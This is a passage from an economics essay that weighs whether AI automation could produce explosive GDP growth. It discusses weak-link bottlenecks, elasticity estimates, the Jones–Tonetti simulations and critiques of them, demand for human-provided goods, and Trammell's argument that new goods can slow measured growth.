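As *x* grows without limit, *s* ÷ *x* approaches zero, and output approaches 1 ÷ (1 − *s*). The same rule applies to travel. If a traveller spends 30% of a journey's time in the air, an instantaneous flight would make the journey 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43, times as fast, because the traveller still has to get to the airport.

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. Unlimited output of everything that software now does would therefore multiply total output by 1 ÷ 0.98, a gain of 2%. For a set of tasks with a 30% share, the gain is 43%, and most of it comes early:

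| Output of the automated tasks | Total output | Their share of spending afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | +18% | 18% |
| 10 times as much | +37% | 4% |
| 100 times as much | +42% | 0.4% |
| Unlimited | +43% | 0% |

The falling share in the last column explains why the gains run out. Acemoglu's formula leaves this out.

For other elasticities, the limit is (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ)). It rises steeply as σ approaches one:

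| Elasticity of substitution | Limit for software (2%) | Limit for tasks with a 30% share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +17% |
| 0.5 | +2% | +43% |
| 0.75 | +6% | 2.9 times |
| 0.9 | +20% | 25 times |
| 0.99 | 7.4 times | 2 quadrillion times |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

The limit on total output is misleadingly high when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is just below one, because getting close to it would take an implausibly large increase in output from the automated tasks. At an elasticity of 0.9, if the automated tasks have a 30% share, getting ten times as much output from them multiplies total output by 1.9, and getting a thousand times as much multiplies it by 4.8.

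Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the formula to a case in which AI does all cognitive work with infinite productivity. Assuming that this work earns a third of GDP and that the elasticity is 0.3, they find that output rises by only about 19%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a calculation by Jones in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP also rises by 19%. The formula gives that result at an elasticity of 0.2.

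These figures leave out two effects that would raise them. First, workers who lose cognitive jobs could move to the remaining human tasks. If they all did, and worked as well as the people already there, the gain from automating cognitive work would be about 48% instead of 19%, even with no additional equipment. Second, cheap software would take over tasks that people do now, in addition to doing more of what software does today, so the relevant share would soon be much larger than 2%.

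### Is the elasticity below one?

Most of the evidence on the elasticity of substitution is about capital and labour as a whole. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of published estimates that puts it at 0.3, and two recent studies that find 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. They argue that the elasticity between individual tasks must be lower, because firms automate more tasks when wages rise, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are. This argument supports an elasticity below one but doesn't establish an exact value, and 0.3 gives much smaller gains than the roughly 0.6 in Epoch AI's GATE model.

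More direct evidence comes from computing's share of US output, which has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since the late 1990s. If the elasticity were above one, the share should have kept rising as computing became cheaper.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), Nordhaus reasoned that computing could make growth accelerate without limit only if it substituted easily for other goods and inputs. If it did, information technology and capital should make up growing shares of the economy, and productivity growth should be speeding up. Most of his tests came out negative. Capital's share of income was rising, but too slowly to bring a singularity within the next few decades.

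Later data are still mixed. The falling share of income that goes to computers is evidence against a singularity, but the capital share that Jones and Tonetti use for US private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, which is evidence for one. At that pace, the capital share would take about another 150 years to reach 100%. Some of the increase may also be higher profits, because Jones and Tonetti assume perfect competition and so count all income that doesn't go to workers as a return on capital.

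### How automation contributed to past growth

Jones and Tonetti use the weak-link formula to measure how much past growth came from automation. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever costs less. A firm switches to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes in later years, because the machine improves much faster than the worker would have.

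This gives a simple breakdown of growth in total factor productivity (TFP):

*TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (growth of machine productivity − growth of labour productivity)*

Labour productivity here means how well people do a task without machines. Jones and Tonetti remark that a college graduate without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays today than in 1950. The baseline includes improvements in labour productivity, along with all other sources of TFP growth. For US private business since 1950, the baseline is at most −0.1% a year, capital's share averages 35%, and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Multiplying capital's share by that 3.6-point gap and adding the baseline gives TFP growth of about 1.2% a year.

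| Sector | Period | TFP growth per year | Human tasks automated per year | Machines' lead over people, points per year (at least) | TFP growth lost without new automation (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950–2023 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950–2021 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers | 1987–2017 | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 2.4% | 5.5 | 57% |
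| Retail trade | 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software and publishing | 1987–2017 | 1.8% | 3.2% | 3.8 | 50% |

The last column comes from a thought experiment in which machines improved as fast as they actually did, but firms never used them for any task that people still did in the first year. In private business, the tasks automated by 1950 would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero. Better machines would then have added almost nothing to growth.

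The data on tasks are the weakest part of this work. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list 100 or more essential tasks for each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. According to these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If the true pace of automation was half that, machines in private business may have improved as little as 0.1 points a year faster than people. For software, the data would no longer rule out that people improved faster than machines.

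The results have also changed between versions. In January 2026 Jones and Tonetti put the lead at 5 points or more and attributed essentially all TFP growth since 1950 to automation. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, attributes about half of past growth to automation. The 3-point lead and the 87% come from the March version. The broad claim that machines improve faster than unaided people is plausible without these figures, but the simulations of the future depend on them.

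### Simulated growth with AI

To simulate future growth, Jones and Tonetti add the feedback from research to the model, so automation speeds up over time. They simulate two scenarios. In one, AI continues past patterns, and machines keep the 3.6-point lead they have had in private business. In the other, machines in every industry improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, where their lead was 9.5 points.

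The most recent figures are in Jones's slides from May 2026. The slides do not print a year beside each figure, but the March paper and the growth rates themselves imply these dates:

| | Growth of income per person | Income compared with steady 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI continues past patterns | 2.3% in 2040, 2.6% in 2060, 3.0% in 2080 | 1.04 times in 2040, 1.15 in 2060, 1.38 in 2080 |
| All machines improve like computers | 4.7% in 2020, 7.3% in 2030, 13.0% in 2040 | 1.5 times in 2030, 3.2 in 2040, 23.5 in 2050 |

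The March version had slower growth in the fast scenario: 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040. Both versions start that scenario in 2020 with growth above 4%, a rate the United States has not come close to sustaining since. The scenario's dates are therefore better read as years after fast automation begins.

Each scenario has three possible endings: machines eventually do every task, people keep 3% of tasks forever, or the human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. If AI continues past patterns, the three endings look the same for about 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines can do every task. Otherwise it falls towards 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. In the fast scenario, the endings differ visibly within decades, and with full automation income becomes infinite shortly before 2060.

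In the intermediate case, growth explodes only if the feedback from ideas to output and back to research is strong enough. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of this feedback in a number, Φ, which must exceed one for an explosion. Φ is 2.06 in the fast scenario and 0.95 in the slow one. When Φ is below one, long-run growth is Φ ÷ (1 − Φ) times the population growth rate, which they set at 1%. With Φ at 0.95, growth eventually reaches 19% a year, though only in the very distant future. A small error in Φ would change this rate a great deal. The formula gives 9% at 0.90 and 32% at 0.97, so the long-run rate is a less reliable result than the finding that growth approaches it slowly.

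### Coey's objections

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) considers the model a reasonable account of the past but thinks it contains nothing specific to AI. In the model, every new idea improves machines at all tasks by the same proportion. Coey instead expects companies to aim their research at the bottlenecks, because those are the most valuable tasks to automate. The model also has no separate stock of AI ideas, so AI cannot speed up its own development before the rest of the economy catches up.

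Companies have always had a reason to work on bottlenecks, as Clancy pointed out in the debate with Besiroglu, and the historical data already reflect their efforts. Coey's objection therefore holds only if AI makes this research more successful than it used to be, which Coey thinks is likely. AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work and choose better experiments, which would change the equation for new ideas that Jones and Tonetti fit to past data.

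Coey also proposes adding digital workers whose numbers grow with investment. This would change less than it seems to, because machines in the model can already fully replace people at any task where they are productive enough, and investment already adds more machines. The outcome depends on when machines become good enough at the last tasks.

Another of Coey's suggestions could matter even if the weak links are permanent. Jones and Tonetti assume that better machines don't make people better at the tasks people keep. But a nurse or an electrician with a good AI assistant may do the same job faster. Jones and Tonetti chose the 0.5% rate of human improvement by "introspection", to fit the low baseline in their data. If AI raised that rate to 3%, growth with permanent weak links would settle at 3% instead of 0.5%.

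Coey admits that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building them. Coey also wrote the criticism before the March revision, and quotes the January forecast that output would be 4% higher by 2040.

### McCluskey's objections

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones's fast scenario. He thinks AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another. As evidence, he cites measurements by the research group METR that show AI completing longer and longer tasks. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of the effect of this transfer.

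The two sides also disagree about how hard the remaining tasks are to automate. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. McCluskey predicts that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. That prediction depends on general-purpose robots, which McCluskey expects around the end of the decade. McCluskey thinks robot software now mainly needs more computing power and data, and that the main obstacles are ordinary hardware engineering problems.

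McCluskey attributes Jones's slow growth almost entirely to the low elasticity and not to the pace of automation. The model's own equations suggest otherwise. As long as capital's share of income is stable, and leaving aside other sources of TFP growth:

*growth of income per person = improvement of labour + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)*

The automation rate is the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. At the historical rate of 1.7% and an elasticity of 0.3, automation contributes 2.4 percentage points to growth. Raising the elasticity to 0.5 increases that to 3.4 points. With an elasticity of 0.3, growth of 30% would require machines to take over about 21% of the remaining human tasks every year. The amount of human work would halve about every three and a half years, compared with every 41 years at the historical rate.

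So the 30% forecast requires automation to happen about twelve times as fast as in the past. General-purpose robots could make that possible, because one design could take over thousands of tasks at once. But METR measured work done on a computer, and McCluskey's extension of the trend to physical work is a conjecture.

Jones in effect replied to this in the May talk, two months before McCluskey's post, using the example of driverless cars. They raced across the desert in 2005, in a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, and more than 20 years later the technology is still spreading. Jones accepts that AI will probably change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and argues only that the change will take decades. Driverless cars are good evidence that the last few percent of a physical task can take a very long time to automate,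 but weaker evidence about robots that learn many tasks together, because engineers built the early cars to do only one thing.

### 99% automation and full automation

If people still have to do 1% of tasks, those tasks eventually limit total output. The limit depends on the elasticity and on whether workers from the automated tasks move to the remaining ones. In the table, people do every task at first, and then machines produce unlimited output in some of them. "Workers move" means that everyone takes up the remaining tasks and does them equally well.

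| Share of tasks automated | Workers stay out, elasticity 0.3 | Workers move, elasticity 0.3 | Workers move, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7 times | 27 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 720 times | 10,000 times |
| 99.9% | 19 times | 19,000 times | 1 million times |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Once output is near the limit, it can grow only as fast as people improve at the remaining tasks or as the number of workers rises. Full automation removes this limit because investment can add machines for every task. This is why Jones says growth will accelerate only after "the vast majority of the weak links" are gone.

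But a limit on the level of output may leave room for a long period of fast growth. An economy that can become 720 times larger before reaching its limit could grow by 30% a year for 25 years, while one that can become only 7.2 times larger could do so for seven and a half years. An economy with 99% automation could therefore look much like a fully automated one for a generation if displaced workers can retrain for the last 1% of tasks, but it could stagnate within a decade if they can't.

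The formula also treats every task as essential to total output, which may be too strict. McCluskey concedes that people may keep jobs such as dementia care and professional sport, but points out that nobody needs these to build factories. If machines can do everything in mining, construction, manufacturing and research, they can multiply without human help, limited only by things like energy. Industrial output could then explode while care homes still depended on human staff. Whether real GDP also exploded would depend on how people divided their spending.

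## Human-made goods, fixed supplies and who buys the output

A task can be a weak link even if machines do it well. Chess programs play better than any person, but Erdil and Besiroglu point out that top human players still earn money because audiences want to watch people compete. Other buyers may also insist on a human provider, or spend their money on things machines can't make more of, such as houses with a sea view. Growth could also fail if the people who receive the income from automated production have little left to buy.

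### The relational sector

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services whose value depends partly on the person who provides them, such as nursing, teaching, therapy, hospitality and craft work. The essay came out in April 2026, around the time Google DeepMind appointed Imas its director of AGI economics, according to *Will AI turn us all into hipsters and artisans?* (The Irish Times, 2026).

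Imas argues that when AI makes ordinary products cheap, real incomes rise, and richer people spend a larger share of their money on relational goods. As evidence, Imas notes that the richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and that the ratio is much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Imas also relies on Comin and colleagues' finding that rising incomes explain most past shifts between sectors. If that continues, the relational sector could gain share even if it were automated as fast as other sectors.

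Philip Trammell, commenting on Imas's essay, objects that comparing rich and poor households today leaves out the invention of new things to buy. The rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer but spend almost nothing on human performers, presumably because inventors have given them other things to buy. Replying to a similar point about artisans, Imas says that most households in the industrial era were still too poor to turn down a cheap machine-made shirt. In Imas's view, demand for the human element returns once basic goods take up little of the household budget.

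In *Seven big advantages human workers have over AI*, Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives reasons why people might want human providers. Fitness advice is cheap, but a personal trainer will also be disappointed if the client doesn't turn up. Human attention is scarce too, which helps explain why the fanciest restaurants employ so many people.

In *How consumer demand could limit AI-driven growth*, published in Understanding AI, Lee doubts forecasts of 30% growth. In a reply to readers, Lee said that average living standards have an effective ceiling, at the point where people have met their material needs. Someone who earns $5 million a year may fly by private jet, but otherwise lives much like someone who earns $500,000.

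One reader, Josh You, objected that this argument is about how rich people can get, not how fast they get there. Raising the average American household's spending from about $82,000 to $500,000 would take 91 years at 2% growth but seven years at 30%, so Lee's ceiling would still allow several years of explosive growth.

### What buyers pay for human work

Most people say they prefer human work. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of survey respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a human than by AI. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) cites experiments in which people rated the same paintings lower for beauty and worth when they were labeled as AI-made.

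Experiments with real money give less support for a human premium. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had 654 Americans read the first part of a short story by GPT-4. Half of them knew AI had written it, and the others believed it was by the novelist Jason Brown. The first group rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower. But when asked how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, they offered only 1.1% less than the second group, a difference that could easily be chance. Among the 37% of participants who said they would pay more for human writing, the difference between the groups could also easily be chance.

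In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a small market for computer games with 1,025 participants. Amateurs and creative professionals designed games by instructing an AI coding agent, and an AI model designed games without human help. Buyers then stated how much of their bonus they would pay, up to $1, to play a game for at least a minute instead of a basic version.

In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateurs', a gap of 0.31 standard deviations. They also offered more for the AI's games than for the professionals', by 0.16 standard deviations. Telling buyers who had designed each game made almost no difference. Across all the studies, the AI's lead was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 6 cents on that 0.8-cent difference,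 so the results don't rule out a modest premium for human design.

Music gives a different result. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026), in *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI*, found that listeners liked AI songs better than human ones but were willing to pay less once they knew a song was AI-made. Pop listeners accounted for most of this effect.

These experiments are fairly good evidence that many people will buy digital entertainment from machines. They provide little evidence about care or teaching, where the customer deals with the provider in person. Imas's best example of such a service is Starbucks, which automated more of its work, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store. But Starbucks was responding to today's machines, and customers might feel differently about better ones.

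### How much a preference for people could limit growth

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how far output could rise if people always wanted humans to do some tasks. They assume that machines produce unlimited amounts of everything else and that all workers move into the human-only tasks.

| Share of today's tasks reserved for people | Elasticity of substitution 0.33 | Elasticity 0.71 | Elasticity 0.83 |
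|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89 times | 36,000 times | 64 million times |
| 10% | 32 times | 3,200 times | 1 million times |
| 25% | 8 times | 128 times | 4,100 times |

Erdil and Besiroglu consider a share of 5–10% and an elasticity of about 0.7 realistic, which would allow decades of growth at 30% a year. Even in the least favourable case, where output rises eightfold, growth would be explosive if the rise took less than eight years. But output in that case would only double if displaced workers did not move into the human-only tasks.

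The reserved share could also be larger than 10%. Imas counts nearly 50 million Americans in relational sectors, about 30% of the labour force. With a 30% share, output could rise 6-fold at an elasticity of 0.33 and 68-fold at 0.71. The formula also assumes homothetic preferences, meaning that rich and poor people split their budgets the same way. Imas instead expects people to want relatively more human services as they get richer.

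On the other hand, 30% is probably too high, because machines could do much of the work in these sectors without customers minding. A reader of Understanding AI suggested that a child looked after by robots might need a person for only ten minutes every two or three hours. One carer could then look after the children of a dozen families.

Tastes may also change. Another reader expected people to choose AI therapists if they were better and cheaper, much as people chose films over plays. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that assuming a fixed preference for human work would have led to bad predictions in the past, since machines have taken over a great many human tasks since the Industrial Revolution and output has grown enormously. They add that AI systems might one day own property and spend money without sharing this preference.

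### Fixed supplies and rank

Some goods stay scarce however capable machines become. A town may have only a hundred houses on the seafront. If everyone's income triples and people spend the same share of it on those houses, the price triples, but there are still only a hundred of them. Real GDP is adjusted for price changes, so the extra spending adds nothing to it.

By the share formula, if goods in fixed supply take 20% of spending and output of everything else grows by 30%, real GDP grows by 24%. If they take 50%, it grows by 15%, and if they take 80%, by 6%. Fixed supplies therefore slow growth drastically only if they come to take up most of people's spending. Housing's share of American household spending has risen by about ten percentage points since 1901, and land accounts for only part of the cost of housing.

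Much of what Lee's $5 million household buys is in fixed supply for another reason. The household pays for exclusive schools and a neighbourhood where other rich people live, and these would lose their appeal if everyone could have them. Machines can't increase this supply by producing more, because only one family in ten can be in the richest tenth.

Imas and Madarász (2024) found in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* that people will pay more for a good when others can't have it. In one experiment, described in Chicago Booth's *What drives our desire for exclusivity*, 274 participants could bid up to $15 for a T-shirt. When the researchers barred some of them at random, the average bid among the rest almost doubled. In later work with Graelin Mandel, Imas auctioned art prints. Making a print exclusive raised its value by 44% if a human had made it, but by only 21% if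 AI had been involved, perhaps because bidders felt AI could always make another.

Imas concludes that the desire for rank will keep people spending after they have enough of everything else. That is plausible for nominal spending, but this kind of spending adds much less to real GDP. A painter can't meet ten times the demand for a unique picture by making ten copies, so the extra money mostly raises the price. The desire for rank can still increase real output when people compete by buying things that producers can make more of, such as larger houses or more elaborate weddings.

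### Zero-sum competition

AI's work can also go into contests for rank. Adair Turner, a former chair of Britain's Financial Services Authority, argues in *AI will not supercharge GDP growth* (2025) that a large and probably growing share of economic activity is a struggle for advantage that leaves total output unchanged. He gives the example of two law firms that both use AI to search every possible precedent. Each prepares a stronger case, but neither gains a lasting advantage. Similarly, if every company uses AI to improve its advertising, consumers get nothing more.

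GDP leaves out most of this extra effort because advertising and commercial legal work are usually inputs, not final services. But if a divorcing couple hire two lawyers, GDP counts both lawyers' fees as consumption, even if their efforts cancel out.

How much such competition slows growth depends on whether it keeps expanding. If it takes a constant share of resources in an economy that consists of workers and machines in fixed proportions, output is lower but can still grow just as fast. If it takes half of all machines after full automation, each dollar of machines yields half as much useful output, and growth by machine replication falls from 30% to 15% before depreciation. Turner gives no estimate of the share. Employment and pay in commercial law have kept growing despite decades of warnings about automation. This fits the argument, but companies may also need more legal work than they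 used to.

### The island of fish and coconuts

One of Moll and Imas's conditions for double-digit growth is that someone buys the additional output. In an earlier essay, *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas uses an imaginary island of 100 workers and 10 owners to illustrate how this condition could fail. The workers use the owners' nets and ladders to catch fish and pick coconuts, and they spend all their wages on these two foods. Each owner eats ten fish and ten coconuts a day and wants no more.

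First, someone invents nets that catch fish by themselves. The fishermen move to the coconut groves, fish become cheap and total output rises. Then someone invents an automatic coconut harvester. The workers now earn nothing, so only the owners can buy food. They buy 200 units a day, although the machines could produce 10,000. If each worker used to eat five of each food a day, output has fallen from 1,200 units a day to 200.

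Output falls because the workers have no other job or income, the owners are full, and the island offers nothing else to buy or invest in. The story also assumes that the workers can't go back to feeding each other. They could fish and pick coconuts with the old nets and ladders, which the owners no longer need, unless the owners kept the workers away from the sea and the trees.

### Imas's numerical example

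Imas also turns the story into a simple model. People buy a certain amount whatever their income, called baseline consumption, and then spend part of each additional dollar. Firms produce only what people want to buy:

*output = baseline consumption ÷ (1 − average fraction of additional income spent)*

Workers spend 90 cents of each additional dollar and owners spend 20 cents. Before AI, workers receive 60% of income and owners receive 40%, so the average fraction spent is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.62. With baseline consumption of 38, output is 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 100.

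AI then cuts workers' share of income to 5% and prices by 30%. The average fraction falls to 0.235. Because people already have most of what they want, baseline consumption rises only to 40, and output drops to 40 ÷ 0.765, or about 52.

The result depends heavily on how much more people want to buy when prices fall. The first row below assumes no response, the second uses Imas's assumption, and the others apply the same formula to stronger responses.

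| Baseline consumption after AI | Output falls if workers' share of income drops below | Output if workers' share is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 60% | 50 |
| 40 | 57% | 52 |
| 60 | 29% | 78 |
| 80 | 0% | 105 |

With Imas's own figure of 40, output starts to fall once labour's share drops by three percentage points. Imas thinks the share would have to collapse for output to shrink, but that is true only in the lower rows of the table.

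### Investment, interest rates and redistribution

The biggest weakness of this version is that the money owners save disappears, when they could use it to build more machines. Imas therefore adds investment, which begins at 15% of output. Investment would have to exceed 50% of output to keep output at 100 after the fall in wages. Imas considers that unrealistic without many more profitable projects, and calculates that output would instead fall to about 37.

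The machine-replication formula gives the opposite result from the same behaviour. Using Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of what digital workers produce, output grows 75% a year before depreciation if people save half of it and every dollar saved becomes a machine. Imas's 15% looks too low, because AI that can do all work should create unusually good investments. But machines that just build other machines pay off only if someone eventually wants what they produce.

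Interest rates normally help balance saving and investment. When people save more, rates fall, and more projects become worth paying for. This stops working if rates reach a floor near zero. Falling prices can make the problem worse. If prices drop by 10% a year, cash gains about 11% in purchasing power, so a project has to earn more than that to be worth the risk. Central banks would try to prevent such a fall, but they might need help from government spending.

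Governments could also give money to people without wages. Imas favours a fund that owns part of the economy's capital and pays every citizen a dividend, as the Alaska Permanent Fund does. Nobody could sell their shares in it. In the numerical example, with baseline consumption at 40, dividends worth about 52% of national income would keep output at 100. That is a very large transfer, but a smaller one would be enough if owners invested more or found more to buy.

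Imas expects people to find new things to buy, since earlier generations never imagined air conditioning or video games, and AI may create products such as life-extending treatments. The later essay adds that the desire for rank is hard to satisfy. Imas concludes that AI will probably not shrink the economy, although weak demand could keep growth towards the lower end of current forecasts.

Too little saving could also shrink the economy. Imas describes *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young workers save for retirement out of their wages. As software lasts longer and replaces programmers, wages fall, so people save less. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting level, as the capital stock shrinks by 65%. With a much higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off. Each period in the model lasts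 30 to 40 years, so governments would have time to respond.

### Temporary shortfalls and lasting changes

On Imas's island, demand is too low, so giving the workers money would raise output immediately, because idle machines could feed them. Money would do much less if everyone already had an income and had made a lasting shift to spending it on therapists, seafront houses and unique paintings. Machines and workers would already be fully employed, so additional spending would mainly raise prices.

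A shortfall can last for years, but ending it produces a burst of growth. If output recovered from 52 to 100 in two years, it would grow by 39% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth excludes such recoveries. After a lasting change in spending, there is no lost output to recover, and growth depends on how fast the supply of what people now want can increase.

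## Why new goods could slow measured growth after full automation

After full automation, growth could still slow if people moved their spending towards goods whose supply grows slowly. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that these could be products nobody has invented yet, rather than beaches, antiques or human company. If new products start out scarce and attract most of people's spending, real GDP could grow slowly even while output of all of today's goods grows extremely fast. This would be true even with perfect data on every price and quantity, because real GDP growth weights each good's growth by its share of spending.

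### An economy with two goods

Trammell's simplest example, from 2025, has only two goods. Everyone has the same utility, the economists' term for how well off a person is:

*utility = log(quantity of good 1) + quantity of good 2*

Each extra unit of good 2 adds 1 to utility, while a little more of good 1 adds less the more of it a person already has. When the two goods cost the same, people buy one unit of good 1 and spend the rest of their money on good 2.

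At first only good 1 exists, and its output grows by 2% a year. When output reaches one unit per person, in year 0, a technological advance automates all production and also makes good 2 possible. Two phases follow:

1. For 14 years, productivity in both goods grows by 30% a year with continuous compounding, and their prices stay equal. People keep buying one unit of good 1 and put all the gains into good 2. By year 14, output per person is e^(0.3 × 14) = e^4.2, or about 67 units: one of good 1 and 66 of good 2. Real GDP has grown by 30% a year.
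2. From then on, productivity in good 1 doubles every year, while productivity in good 2 stands still. Each year the price of good 1 halves and people buy twice as much of it, so it keeps 1/67 of spending.

The share formula then gives:

*growth of real GDP = 1/67 × 100% + 66/67 × 0% = 1.5%*

The Fisher index, which also uses the new prices, gives 1.1%. Either way, growth is lower than before the advance. If nobody had invented good 2, real GDP would have grown by 30% a year for 14 years and then by 100% a year.

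People are still much better off with good 2. In year 14 their utility is 66, compared with log(67), or 4.2, if they had only good 1. Output of good 1 would have to double about 89 more times to give them the same utility on its own.

The example includes 14 years of explosive growth, at 30% a year, and the later slowdown depends on those years. It therefore does not show that full automation could leave growth low from the start. If productivity in good 2 had stood still from year 0, nobody would have bought any, and GDP would have grown as fast as the output of good 1. Trammell also gives no reason why machines should suddenly stop getting better at making good 2.

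How far growth falls depends on how quickly people lose interest in good 1. If utility is logarithmic, they never lose interest completely, so good 1 keeps its small share of spending, and GDP growth would still rise if output of good 1 grew faster. If the benefit from good 1 had a ceiling, its share would shrink towards zero, and GDP would almost stop growing even though output of good 1 kept doubling.

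### Food and string quartets

Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, build such a ceiling into their model. They assume that even an infinite supply of apples on a given day would provide only so much utility:

*utility from a good = ceiling − (quantity + constant)^(1−θ) ÷ (θ − 1)*

The exponent θ (theta) is above one, and the higher it is, the sooner people tire of a good. The constant makes the utility of having none of the good equal to zero. Total utility is the sum of the utility from each good.

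In an example from Trammell's essay, an economy produces only food until someone invents string quartets. The quantity of food grows by 5% a year and the quantity of quartets by 1%. Food becomes plentiful faster, so its relative price falls and its share of spending shrinks. With θ at 2 and both goods already plentiful, spending on food falls by about 4% a year relative to spending on quartets. When each good accounts for half of spending, GDP grows by 3% a year. Fifty years later, food's share is 13% and GDP grows by 1.5%. In the long run, growth falls towards 1%.

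People in this economy have exactly as much food as they would have had without the invention, and they also have music. Yet their real GDP ends up lower than it would have been with food alone, and the gap keeps widening.

Trammell extends the example to a long list of goods. Food grows by 5% a year, string quartets by 5/2%, haircuts by 5/3%, and so on. If inventors stop after *n* goods, long-run growth is (5/*n*)%. Each invention makes people better off but lowers the growth rate.

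Real GDP would still look like a good guide to living standards in such a world. Countries with a higher GDP could afford more of the goods available that year. A bad harvest or a recession would lower both GDP and living standards, and over a century both would rise. GDP would mislead only in comparisons between two possible futures, because people could be better off in the one with slower growth.

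It is less obvious that later inventions should grow more slowly than earlier ones. The output of semiconductors, a recent invention, has grown far faster than that of musical performances. Trammell argues that new goods might still slow growth because researchers have to divide their time among more products, and because producers often learn by doing, which is slow while a product is expensive and sells in small numbers.

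The first reason is that new goods can spread research more thinly, even if AI greatly increases the total. In the simplest version, the growth rate of a good's productivity is proportional to the number of researchers working on it. If AI multiplied research effort by ten but the number of goods by twenty, each good would get half as much research as before, and growth would halve. If the number of goods only doubled, growth would be five times as fast.

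### Homothetic preferences and the order of events

Most growth models avoid these results by assuming homothetic preferences, under which someone with ten times the income buys ten times as much of everything. Engel's law shows that people do not behave this way.

If everyone has the same homothetic preferences and these never change, real GDP grows at the same rate as utility, ignoring saving, government and trade. Such preferences can be written as a utility function that doubles when all quantities double. Shoppers buy goods in amounts that make relative prices match how much an extra unit of each good adds to utility. Weighting each good's growth by its share of spending, as real GDP does, therefore gives exactly this rate. Utility depends only on what people consume now, so real GDP doesn't depend on the path the economy took to get there.

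The ceilings in the food and quartets example break this condition. Most people would rather have a loaf of bread than a crumb and one second of music. If both options were a billion times larger, they would prefer the crumbs and music, because nobody can enjoy a billion loaves. With homothetic preferences, scaling both options by the same factor could never reverse the choice.

Without homothetic preferences, real GDP depends on the order of events. The utility function of the two-good example can illustrate this. Suppose each person starts with one unit of each good and ends up with two units of good 1 and nine of good 2. Spending on good 1 always equals the price of one unit of good 2, so its share is a half at the start and a tenth once people have nine units of good 2. Chain-weighting in very small steps gives these results:

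| | Good 1 grows first | Good 2 grows first |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of doubling good 1 | 1.41 times | 1.07 times |
| Effect of raising good 2 from one unit to nine | 5 times | 5 times |
| Real GDP at the end | 7.1 times the start | 5.4 times the start |

Both economies begin and end with the same goods and prices. Good 1 counts for more in the first economy because it doubled while it still had a large share of spending.

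If an economy followed the first route up and the second one back down, everyone would have what they started with, but chained real GDP would be 32% higher. After ten such loops it would be 16 times as high. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell imagined a United States where the iPhone came out in 1971 and the microwave in 2006, but where 1950 and 2025 were the same as in reality. Trammell said that measured growth over those 75 years could be any number, given a suitable history in between.

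Real economies don't return to where they started, so we can't infer much from this result about the size of the problem in practice. Trammell thinks real GDP is only weakly related to prosperity across possible futures 20 or more years ahead, but supports this with examples and doesn't try to estimate the relationship.

Going back to measuring GDP at the prices of a fixed base year would remove the dependence on history, but Trammell rejects this. If someone turned the oceans into orange juice, GDP at the old price of juice would explode, even though people would only have gained free orange juice. Trammell suggests using different measures for different questions, such as energy consumption to measure how fast humanity is using up the universe's resources. For welfare, Trammell and Jones propose a measure based on what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying.

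### Books and mid-life goods

In the two-good example, growth is low because one good stops improving. Trammell also describes an economy in which every good eventually becomes unlimited and free, yet growth never speeds up. Trammell compares the goods to books. Anyone can now open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but readers spend their money on new books.

People get at most one unit of utility from each book:

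*utility from a book = 1 − e^(−quantity)*

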